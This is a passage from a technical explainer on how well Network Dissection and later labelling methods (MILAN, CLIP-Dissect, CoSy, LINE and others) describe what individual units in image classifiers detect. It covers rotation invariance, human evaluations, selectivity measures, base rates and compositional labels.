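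$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r)$$

where $Q^{T}$, the transpose of $Q$, is the reverse rotation. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every image.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the later layers could be retrained to work with rotated activations. They froze a scene-trained AlexNet up to pool5, reset the later layers to random weights and retrained them. Accuracy rose from 50.3% in the original network to 51.9% with the normal pool5 activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

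The result is convincing but not surprising, because the first step after pool5 is a weighted sum whose weights can undo the rotation. Ordinary gradient descent, starting from random weights that favour no direction, should also work about equally well on the original and rotated versions.

### Why the class pictures stay the same

The same rotation that removes most of the concept labels leaves gradient saliency unchanged. For every image $x$,

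$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

because $Q^{T}Q$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The two networks also agree after any small change to a pixel, so all of their input gradients are equal. Occlusion maps are equal too, since they depend only on the outputs.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argues that every attribution method should give identical attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. The paper calls this property implementation invariance.

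Grad-CAM needs a separate argument because it uses the activations inside the network. Let $a_p$ be the list of activations at position $p$, and $\alpha$ the list of Grad-CAM weights, one per unit. In the rotated network, the activations become $Qa_p$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations rotates in the same way at every position. The weights are averages of those gradients, so they become $Q\alpha$. The weighted sum is then

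$$(Q\alpha)^{T}(Qa_p) = \alpha^{T}Q^{T}Qa_p = \alpha^{T}a_p$$

Each position therefore keeps its value, and the final ReLU gives the same map. A class activation map is unchanged for the same reason.

We can check this with the two-unit example by replacing A and B with the mixtures (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. The bedroom weights of 0.1 and 2 then become 2.1/√2 and 1.9/√2, or about 1.48 and 1.34.

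| Position | (A + B)/√2 | (B − A)/√2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5.66 | −5.66 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 4.24 | −4.24 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 |

The weighted sums match the original class activation map, but the contributions of the individual units differ. Units A and B contributed 1.4 and 6, while the two mixtures contribute 17.85 and −10.45. Both pairs add up to 7.4. So ranking units by contribution, as Zhou and colleagues did, depends on the choice of units just as dissection does, even though the ranking uses the class weights.

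*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) lists deconvolution and guided backpropagation among the earlier methods that lack implementation invariance. For example, a network could compute a score as ReLU(x) or as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), which are equal for every x. When x is positive, the gradient is 1 in both cases, but guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first version and 2 for the second because it discards the negative signal from the subtracted term.

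Grad-CAM isn't fully invariant either. The derivation covers only a rotation of the chosen layer, and Viering and colleagues altered Grad-CAM's maps with small changes to the network's architecture.

### Does training favour the units?

The rotation experiment could mean that dissection reveals a set of directions that training favours. It could also mean that dissection describes coordinates that the network's behaviour doesn't fix, much as a map could use north and east or any other pair of perpendicular directions.

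The case for arbitrary coordinates is that the original and rotated networks make the same predictions, yet one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. If someone inferred from the labels that a network recognises bedrooms by detecting lamps, that might be true of one network and not the other.

The number of detectors can also fall without a deliberate rotation. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the scene-classifying AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. This version was about as accurate as the standard one (50.5% against 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. The researchers suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its activations as it learns. By contrast, three ordinary training runs from different random weights ended with similar numbers of detectors.

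The main argument for favoured directions is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the units in such a layer a "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with them, but adds that features often don't.

Suppose two units have values of 3 and −3 before the ReLU. The ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, and rotating them afterwards loses nothing. But if the rotation comes first, the values become 0 and −4.24, and the ReLU turns both into 0, so no later layer can recover the 3.

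Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network that classified images with 92% accuracy. They rotated the values in a layer before the ReLU, froze the result and retrained the layers above it, but the network did not recover its accuracy. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights. This is compatible with the retraining result of Zhou and colleagues, who rotated the activations after the ReLU, where the next layer could undo the change. The result from Brown and colleagues means that the units matter to how the network computes, even if the outputs alone can't identify them.

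There is also direct evidence that the choice of nonlinearity (the step that the ReLU performs in these networks) influences the directions. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, using nonlinearities that act along directions other than the units. After training, the activations clustered around those directions and not around the units. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity caused the clustering, though the networks were small and weren't classifiers. Clustering also doesn't guarantee that each direction stands for something a person could name.

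If training favours particular directions, separately trained networks might be expected to find similar ones. The evidence is mixed:

- Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, matched units between pairs of image classifiers by how similarly they responded to the same images. The match got worse as they rotated one network of the pair. This held for networks with different random starting weights, different architectures and different training datasets.
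- Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks do not converge on one set of directions. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match between their units. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

These findings are compatible, because units can match across networks better than random mixtures do and still match poorly. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found this in 12 language models, where the average correlation between matched units was 0.27 and a random rotation lowered it to 0.25. They also point out that a direction can recur across networks without having a meaning that people recognise, or have such a meaning without recurring. Network Dissection tests only whether the meaning is recognisable.

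Even for that purpose, the units aren't the best available directions. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched for a better rotation in the last layers of several image classifiers. They reasoned that an image patch usually shows a car, a plane or the sky, not all three, so with good directions only a few detectors should respond to each patch. They used this property to find directions without concept labels, then labelled them with Bau and colleagues' procedure. The new directions scored as more interpretable than the original units. The 80% drop after a random rotation therefore shows only that the units are much better than typical directions.

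However, a rotation gives a layer only as many directions as it has units. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* and later work that *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reviews, networks may represent many more features than they have units by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If so, 256 labels could not cover everything that conv5 represents, whichever perpendicular directions one chose to label.

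## Do the highlighted regions match their labels?

A unit can receive a concept label with an IoU of only 0.05, so a person looking at the highlights may well disagree with the label. Bau and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used an AlexNet trained on Places205, the scene photographs from the 2014 study, because workers in that study had already described its units.

### The crowd-worker test

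The extended account by Zhou and colleagues describes the procedure in most detail:

1. Three workers independently described each unit in a short phrase after looking at the image patches that activated it most. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one its writer was most confident about if the workers disagreed.
2. Raters looked at each phrase with the patches and decided whether it was valid. Units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable, and the rest dropped out of the test.
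3. For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, together with a phrase. They answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The phrase was either the human description or the concept label from Network Dissection, and the raters didn't know which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Dissection labels accepted | Accepted dissection labels as a share of all units |
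|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the others. At conv5, the best layer, raters confirmed the dissection label for 71% of 194 units. That is 138 units, or 54% of the layer's 256. In the first layer, they confirmed the label for about a fifth of the units.

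The human descriptions help put the 71% in context. One group of raters had approved a phrase for every interpretable unit, yet a second group rejected 9% of those phrases at conv5. Raters would probably have rejected a few labels from a perfect labelling program too.

Bau and colleagues describe the percentages as the share of labels that raters found descriptive, while Zhou and colleagues call them average positive votes. These measures can differ widely. If three raters vote on each of four labels and every label gets two yes votes, the average is 67%, but a majority rule accepts all four labels, giving 100%. The percentages fit the first description better because, in the small groups, they all correspond to whole numbers of units, such as 6 of 8 or 9 of 23. Averages of votes would often fall in between.

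### Textures did worst

The results for conv5 varied with the type of concept:

| Type | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |

Raters accepted the human-written phrase for 22 of the 23 texture units, but the Network Dissection label for only 9. The most likely cause is Broden's vocabulary, which has just 47 texture words, while a person can write any phrase. Bau and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the first layer, conv1, where Broden's colours and textures matched only a minority of the units well. Raters accepted 5 of 19 texture labels at that layer.

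For scenes, the dissection labels did better than the human descriptions by only one unit. At conv4 the human descriptions did better, with 10 of 14 accepted against 4 of 14 dissection labels. These groups are too small to show whether the program is good or bad at naming scenes.

### What the test left out

Network Dissection also labels the 62 conv5 units that had no valid human description, but raters never judged those labels. The share of good labels in the layer would be 54% if all 62 were wrong and 78% if all were right. The true figure is probably near the lower end, since workers had failed to find a valid description for these units. It could be a little higher if Network Dissection detected patterns that the workers missed.

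The accounts of the test also don't mention the IoU cut-off of 0.04, so some of the rejected labels may belong to units that Network Dissection wouldn't count as detectors. If so, the 71% would understate how well its detector labels match.

The choice of images, by contrast, made it easier for labels to pass. Raters saw only the 15 images with the strongest responses, and a phrase had to fit only most of them, so a label could pass with seven mismatches. A label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets, also passes easily. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels to a concept, a score based only on strongly activating images didn't fall for any unit, whereas IoU fell for 99.8% of them. The 71% therefore measures only how well labels fit the images that activate a unit most strongly.

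### Crosswalks and windows

Network Dissection and people gave different labels to the same highlighted regions for two conv4 units. Network Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines". It labelled the other "chequered", and people called it a "windows" detector.

Both descriptions can fit the same 15 images, since a crosswalk consists of parallel stripes and the windows of an office building form a grid. Asking raters a yes-or-no question about one phrase at a time can't settle which description is better, because they might accept both. Testing the units on different images could settle it. For the first unit, "horizontal lines" is better if the unit also responds to blinds and staircases, while "crosswalk" is better if it responds to crosswalks from every angle but not to blinds.

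The IoU scores don't fully settle the second case either, because texture and object scores come from different photographs and texture labels cover whole images. A small difference between the two scores could come from the datasets rather than the unit.

The program may have labeled the first unit "crosswalk" because Broden had no closer word for horizontal lines.

### Radiologists name the units

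Broden's labels are even less useful for medical images. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) therefore highlighted image regions as Network Dissection does, but had two breast-imaging radiologists and a medical physicist describe them.

The researchers took four networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained them further on mammograms, which are breast X-rays. The networks learned only whether a patch counted as positive for cancer. The experts then looked at the patches that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and could open the whole mammogram for context. They recorded whether the patches shared a recognisable phenomenon and, if so, what it was and how it related to breast cancer.

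Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Many units matched its categories. Experts named one "calcified vessels" and another "masses with spiculated edge", meaning masses with spikes radiating from them. Others responded to dense tissue or structures near the nipple. One unit responded to the pectoral muscle, which had no matching category. Some units had no clear connection to cancer, and others responded to a mix of phenomena, such as masses and calcifications.

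The study makes it plausible that networks develop recognisable medical detectors without any labels for them. But it does not report how many of the 134 units matched BI-RADS or how often the experts, who were also among the paper's authors, agreed with each other. The researchers chose some units at random and others because their strongest patches mostly contained cancer, which made those units more likely to match a cancer vocabulary. As in the crowd-worker test, the experts judged units by their strongest responses.

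### Later methods for naming units

Experts can name a few hundred units at most, and Network Dissection can only label units with concepts in its dataset, so researchers looked for automatic methods with larger vocabularies.

MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced, writes a free description such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Its developers collected about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 units in seven networks. They trained a captioning model on these to estimate how likely a person would be to describe a unit's highlighted regions with a particular phrase. For a phrase $d$ and the highlighted regions $E$ from a unit's 15 strongest images, MILAN maximises

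$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term rewards phrases that fit the regions. The second penalises phrases that people use for all kinds of units, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 for units in general, while "dog faces" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.15 and −0.92, so MILAN chooses "dog faces", even though "animals" is the more likely caption.

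*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units using CLIP, a network that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. A user supplies any list of words, and the program picks the one whose CLIP scores best match the images that activate the unit most. This requires neither outlines nor human descriptions of units. In a comparison on example units, CLIP-Dissect found labels such as "graduating" and "nursery", and Network Dissection did well on low-level concepts.

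The labels can depend heavily on which images the program is given. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000. Depending on the number, CLIP-Dissect labeled one unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and another "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles". The first unit's labels are at least related, but "sculpture" has little to do with "python".

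Newer methods use language models to write the labels. Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), captions the most active parts of the images that activate a unit most strongly, has a language model condense the captions into possible labels, and generates images of those labels. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) gives a language model tools for experiments, so it can view strongly activating images and generate or edit images before writing a description.

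*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a unit's label in a loop, starting with ImageNet class names that activate the unit. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then proposes a broader concept that covers the best ones, and the program keeps whichever concept scored highest. For one unit, the search started with "pool table", but pictures of "weightlifting" activated the unit more strongly.

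### Agreement with human descriptions

Researchers have also compared the labels of these methods directly with what people write. The paper on MILAN includes such a comparison for Network Dissection, using networks whose human descriptions MILAN hadn't seen in training. It measured the agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. Higher scores are better:

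| Network | Network Dissection | Ordinary image captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Network Dissection came last of the three methods on every network. A fourth method, which combines Broden concepts with logical operators such as "or", scored much lower still, from 0.01 to 0.03. This version of Network Dissection took its regions from segmentation models, so it already had a larger vocabulary than the version in the crowd-worker test.

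Some of MILAN's advantage probably comes from style. It was trained on the same kind of human descriptions that were used to score both methods, whereas Network Dissection outputs a word or two. If a person writes "the tops of table lamps", the label "lamp" may be correct and still score poorly. But some of the gap must come from Network Dissection's vocabulary, which has no clear equivalent for some of the things units respond to, such as splashes of water.

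Free descriptions also introduce new kinds of errors. MILAN called one unit "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". It called another "similar color patterns" where the human description was "sea life". Its developers describe the comparison with human descriptions as a basic check of the models inside MILAN, not as direct evidence that the tool is reliable.

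### Testing a label with generated images

Agreement with people is a limited test if they saw only the images that activated the unit most strongly. *CoSy* tests each label by using an image generator to make pictures of the named concept. It runs them through the network and compares the unit's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. The main score is the AUC (area under the curve), the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph. If the activations are 5 and 3 for two generated pictures and 4, 1, 0 and 0 for four controls, the generated picture has the higher activation in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. A label unrelated to the unit should score about 0.5.

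The test works on units whose function is known. For the output units of four ImageNet classifiers, correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

In deeper hidden layers, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect did best. INVERT picks the dataset label that best separates strongly activating images from others. Zaigrajew and colleagues later ran the same kind of test with newer methods. These are the AUC scores from both studies for the layer just before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

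| Labelling method | *CoSy*, 2024 | *LINE*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 | not tested |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| INVERT | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | not tested | 0.85 |
| LINE | not tested | 0.97 |

Scores for the same method differ by 0.08 between the two studies. The first used 50 random units and the second 100, so some of the difference may come from which units they sampled. Small gaps between methods in either column are therefore weak evidence that the methods differ.

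MILAN agreed best with human descriptions but did no better than chance in CoSy's test. Its labels included "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the generator couldn't illustrate it. All the methods in CoSy also tended to score lower in earlier layers, much as raters had rejected more of Network Dissection's labels at conv1 than at conv5.

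Neither comparison includes Network Dissection, so it has no CoSy score to compare with its 71%. Network Dissection needs an activation map to compare with labelled regions, but many of the layers in these comparisons output only one number per unit for a whole image.

The winning methods also have an advantage in CoSy's tests. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, one of the scores CoSy reports. LINE searches for words whose generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy then tests those words with pictures from the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL, when both use their standard settings. A quirk of the generator that raises a unit's activation could help LINE in both the search and the test.

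### The problem of labels that are too narrow

A more general weakness of generated pictures is that they don't reveal when a label is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to all cats, and a program labels it "black cat". Every picture generated from that label shows a black cat and activates the unit, so the label gets an excellent score even though the unit also responds to white cats.

When Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of a concept's labels, IoU fell as it should for 94% of units, but the kind of AUC that CoSy uses fell for only 53%. CoSy's other measure, the difference between average activations on generated and control images, fell for 60%. Rating only the strongest images favours labels that are too broad, while testing on generated images favours labels that are too narrow. A method can do well on both tests even if its labels are too broad or too narrow.

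### Predicting the unit's activations

A stricter test is whether someone who knows only the label could predict how strongly the unit responds to new images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) automates this test with SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. For the label "lamp", SigLIP estimates the probability that each image contains a lamp, and the score is the correlation between those probabilities and the unit's activations. The test uses images that activate the unit weakly as well as those that activate it strongly.

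Oikarinen and Weng found that existing labels, including those from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, predicted activations poorly. They proposed describing each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Unlike a one-word label, this can express that a unit responds more to dogs than to cats. These descriptions predicted activations much better, as one would expect, because a program fits the weights to the activations and can use up to ten concepts.

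*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test that used people instead of SigLIP. Raters looked at individual images and said whether the concept was present. Asking three raters about every image in the dataset would have cost about $600 per label, or $108,000 for the whole study.

Most images would also have been useless, because few contain the concept. The researchers therefore showed raters mainly the images that matter most to the correlation. Let $\bar a(x)$ be the unit's activation for image $x$ and $\bar c(x)$ be SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both measured relative to their averages. The chance of choosing an image is roughly proportional to

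$$\left| \bar a(x) \, \bar c(x) \right|$$

The calculation then gives less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen, so that the selection doesn't bias the result.

Raters' mistakes were the other problem. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", they were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate finds about 9 of them but also reports lizards in about 129 of the others. A majority vote is also unreliable when the concept is rare. If 1% of images contain it, the probability that it is present is 6% when two of three raters say yes and 75% when all three do. The researchers used this kind of calculation instead of a simple vote, which, together with the selection of images, reduced the cost of the study to $720.

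On two vision networks, weighted sums of concepts matched the units best overall, ahead of labels from language models. This result is meaningful because people made the judgments. But two of the study's authors had developed the winning method, and it fits its weights to activations across the whole dataset, which is very close to what the study measures.

The 2026 scores from Zaigrajew and colleagues depend heavily on the choice of test. LINE's labels had an AUC of at least 0.93 on all six networks, but the correlation between the units' activations and SigLIP's match scores for the same labels averaged less than 0.1 on every network. The low correlation doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because SigLIP's scores probably vary for many reasons unrelated to the unit. On the two networks trained on scenes, though, LINE had the highest AUC and Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation.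 The best labelling method for those networks therefore depends on whether a label should name something that strongly activates the unit or predict the unit's responses to ordinary photographs.

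## Does a matching label mean that the unit detects the concept?

Neither an IoU above 0.04 nor a rater's approval of the 15 images that activate it most strongly guarantees that a unit labeled "airplane" responds to airplanes and little else, as a reader of the label would probably expect. Two studies from 2020 tested single units on large sets of photographs, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

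### An airplane unit and a butterfly unit

Bau and colleagues examined unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. Its highlights matched airplanes in scene photographs with an IoU of 9.0%. They then used the unit as an airplane classifier on ImageNet, whose photographs were not used to train the network. They classified a photograph as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's activation map exceeded 23.4. This rule separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other 998 classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

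Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of airplane photographs above the threshold, and specificity, the share of other photographs below it. Guessing gives 50%. The network was never given airplane labels, so 85.6% is good evidence that the unit carries information about airplanes, including in photographs that weren't used to label the unit.

Gale, Martin and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They recorded how units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet responded to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit in the first fully connected layer looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly showed them. (Network Dissection couldn't have labelled this unit, because the unit outputs a single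 number instead of a map.) That precision of 98% is far above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. But the collection held 1,241 Monarch photographs, so the top 60 contained only 5% of them, and 72 other Monarch photographs didn't activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold finds more of the butterflies but also lets in more of everything else. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a score called informedness:

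$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The butterfly unit scored 0.82 at its best threshold, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above that threshold were not Monarchs. Their counts imply a slightly lower figure, though the difference doesn't affect the argument. The unit did not respond to 72 Monarch photographs, which limits its sensitivity to 94.2%. A score of 0.82 then requires a specificity of at least 87.8%, so at most 98.7% of the photographs above the threshold can be of something other than Monarchs.

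| Threshold for the butterfly unit | Monarchs above it | Share of photographs above it that are Monarchs |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 strongest photographs | 5% | 98% |
| The best informedness | At most 94% | About 1% |

No threshold did well on both measures. No unit in the network could pick out more than 8% of a class without a false alarm. Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

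### Why most alarms are false

The results of the two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. An informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, so the butterfly unit scores higher than the airplane unit on the scale that Bau and colleagues used. The comparison favors the butterfly unit, because Gale and colleagues left out photographs that the network had misclassified and chose the threshold that suited the unit best. Even so, Bau and colleagues counted as a success a result that Gale and colleagues would have counted as a failure.

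The main reason is the base rate, the share of photographs that contain the concept. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-t)(1-b)}$$

Bau and colleagues report only the average of $s$ and $t$ for the airplane unit, which is 85.6%. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about 0.2% of the photographs, so 100,000 photographs would include about 200 airplanes. If $s$ and $t$ are both 85.6%, the unit responds to 171 of those 200 and to 14.4% of the other 99,800, which is 14,371 photographs. Only 171 of the 14,542 photographs it responds to, or 1.2%, show airplanes.

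| Share of photographs with an airplane | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.6% |
| 14.4% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% |

The unit is the same in every row. A response always multiplies the odds of an airplane by about six (0.856/0.144), but if airplanes are very rare, the odds are still small after a response. At a base rate of 0.2%, the unit would need a specificity of 99.8% for half of its responses to be correct.

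Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" in two senses, which adds to the apparent conflict. Their methods section defines it in the usual way, as the share of photographs outside the class that exceed the threshold. For the butterfly unit, that share is at most about 12%. The 99% figure in their results is the share of photographs above the threshold that lie outside the class. A reader who took it in the usual sense would conclude that the unit responds to nearly every photograph outside the class.

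### Testing units that dissection had labelled "bus"

The butterfly unit says nothing directly about Network Dissection, so Gale and colleagues also tested units that the method had named. They chose "bus" because ImageNet has three classes of bus, and used 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. These are the results for the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks:

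| Network | IoU for "bus" | Average activation, buses | Average activation, other photographs | Buses among the 100 strongest photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |

On average, all three units respond three to eight times as strongly to buses as to other photographs. A random set of 100 photographs would include a bus only about one time in three, so 45 and 27 buses in the top 100 are far above chance. But none of the 49 "bus" units that Gale and colleagues list for these networks had more than 58 buses in its top 100.

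The unit with no buses in its top 100 shows how rarity affects this measure too. If 0.2% of the 99,700 photographs without a bus activate the unit more strongly than any bus does, those 199 photographs are more than enough to fill the top 100. The unit could still respond more strongly to most buses than to 99% of the other photographs.

The result is still a problem for the unit's label, which depends on the photographs in Broden. Dissection highlights come from a unit's strongest responses, and someone who saw only the 100 ImageNet photographs that activate this unit most strongly would have had no reason to call it a bus unit.

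ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, which makes the units look somewhat worse than they are. If a street scene labeled "traffic light" has a bus in the background, a correct response to the bus counts as a false alarm. This might explain some of the errors, but probably not thousands of them.

### Other measures of selectivity

Gale and colleagues found that several common measures disagree about the same unit. One compares a unit's average activation for a class, $\mu_A$, with its average for all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

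$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

A unit that responds to one photograph of a class and to nothing else gets a perfect score of 1, although it misses the rest of the class. A unit in the second fully connected layer scored 0.94 for one class, but only 11 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly came from that class. Another unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw".

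Activation maximisation produced different results again. Gale and colleagues used it to generate 100 images for each of 3,299 units and asked people whether each unit's images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for 59% of the output units, but only 4% of the conv5 units. People saw dogs in the generated images for one conv5 unit. The photograph that activated this unit most did show a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

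### How much depends on the word "detector"?

Gale and colleagues call the question of how selective a detector must be "a terminological point". The strictest standard requires a unit to respond more strongly to every member of a class than to anything else, and none of the units they tested in AlexNet's hidden layers met it. They also describe a more moderate standard, which requires some threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

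Whether a unit meets the moderate standard depends on the photographs as well as the unit. Under the assumptions above, the airplane unit has more hits than misses at its threshold of 23.4. It has more hits than false alarms only if airplanes appear in over 14.4% of the photographs. It might therefore count as a detector in a collection of airport pictures but not in ImageNet.

The studies agree on most of the facts. Some units respond much more to one kind of object than to others, and none of them identifies a rare object reliably. The word "detects" still matters because people draw conclusions from it. A sixfold rise in the odds is meaningful evidence that the network has learned something about airplanes, but anyone who sees the airplane unit respond to an ordinary photograph and concludes that it contains an airplane will usually be wrong.

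A unit's label can be a poor guide to what the unit highlights, even on the kind of photographs that produced the label. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured the overlap between highlights and labeled concepts for a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using the scene photographs from Broden. On average, only 14% of a unit's highlighted area lay on the concept in its label. The highlight touched the concept at all in only 14% of the photographs that had a highlight. Most of these labels were scenes, which cover the whole photograph, so a slightly misplaced outline can't explain the low figures.

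A unit labelled "airplane" might respond to an airplane together with the sky around it. La Rosa and colleagues tested this by covering everything except the labelled concept and comparing the unit's activations before and after. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern, averaged 0.62 for ResNet-18 and 0.27 for AlexNet. The surroundings therefore seem to matter, especially in AlexNet. But cosine similarity ignores the size of the activations, so a unit whose activations all fell to a tenth would still score 1. The test also relies on unnaturally altered photographs, as deletion tests for saliency maps do.

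### What the threshold hides

All of these labels describe the top 0.5% or 1% of a unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues varied this share from 0.25% to 4% for two units from the scene-trained AlexNet. At 0.5%, one unit matched "painting" and the other "horse", but at looser thresholds both matched "brown". They took this to mean that both units are generally sensitive to brown, and that the tight threshold shows what each responds to more specifically.

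The arithmetic of IoU could produce the same change without any stronger preference for brown at lower activations. Suppose paintings cover 1% of all pixels and brown covers 10%:

| | 0.5% of pixels highlighted | 4% of pixels highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the highlights on paintings | 50% | 15% |
| Share of the highlights that is brown | 80% | 60% |
| IoU with "painting" | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| IoU with "brown" | 0.04 | 0.21 |

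The label changes from "painting" to "brown" even though a smaller share of the highlighted area is now brown. Brown covers a large area, so small highlights can't overlap with much of it, but larger ones can.

La Rosa and colleagues found the same shift from objects to colours when they lowered the threshold, but argue that concept size can't fully explain it, because colours and objects have similar average areas, yet colour labels become more common while object labels become rarer. This argument is weak if the average is taken per image, because IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, and the average colour appears in over a hundred times as many Broden images as the average object. Their better argument is that equally large shares taken from the top and bottom of a unit's activations got different kinds of label, which suggests that units respond to different things at different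 levels of activation.

### Labels made of several concepts

Combining concepts can make labels more accurate. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Network Dissection's threshold and IoU score but replaced the single-word label with a formula that uses "and", "or" and "not", such as "(water or river) and not blue".

The 1,105 concepts can form about 12 billion three-concept formulas, counting different orders separately. The program therefore uses a beam search. It starts with the ten concepts that match the unit best, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

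A unit labeled "bullring" in a ResNet-18 scene classifier shows the benefit of combining concepts. The single-word label had an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which added volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was only the best single-word label.

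Suppose such a unit highlights 100 pixels, with 20 on bullrings, 20 on tennis courts, 20 on baseball fields and 40 on other things. If each kind of ground covers 60 pixels in total, the IoU is 20/140 = 0.14 for "bullring" and 60/220 = 0.27 for all three together.

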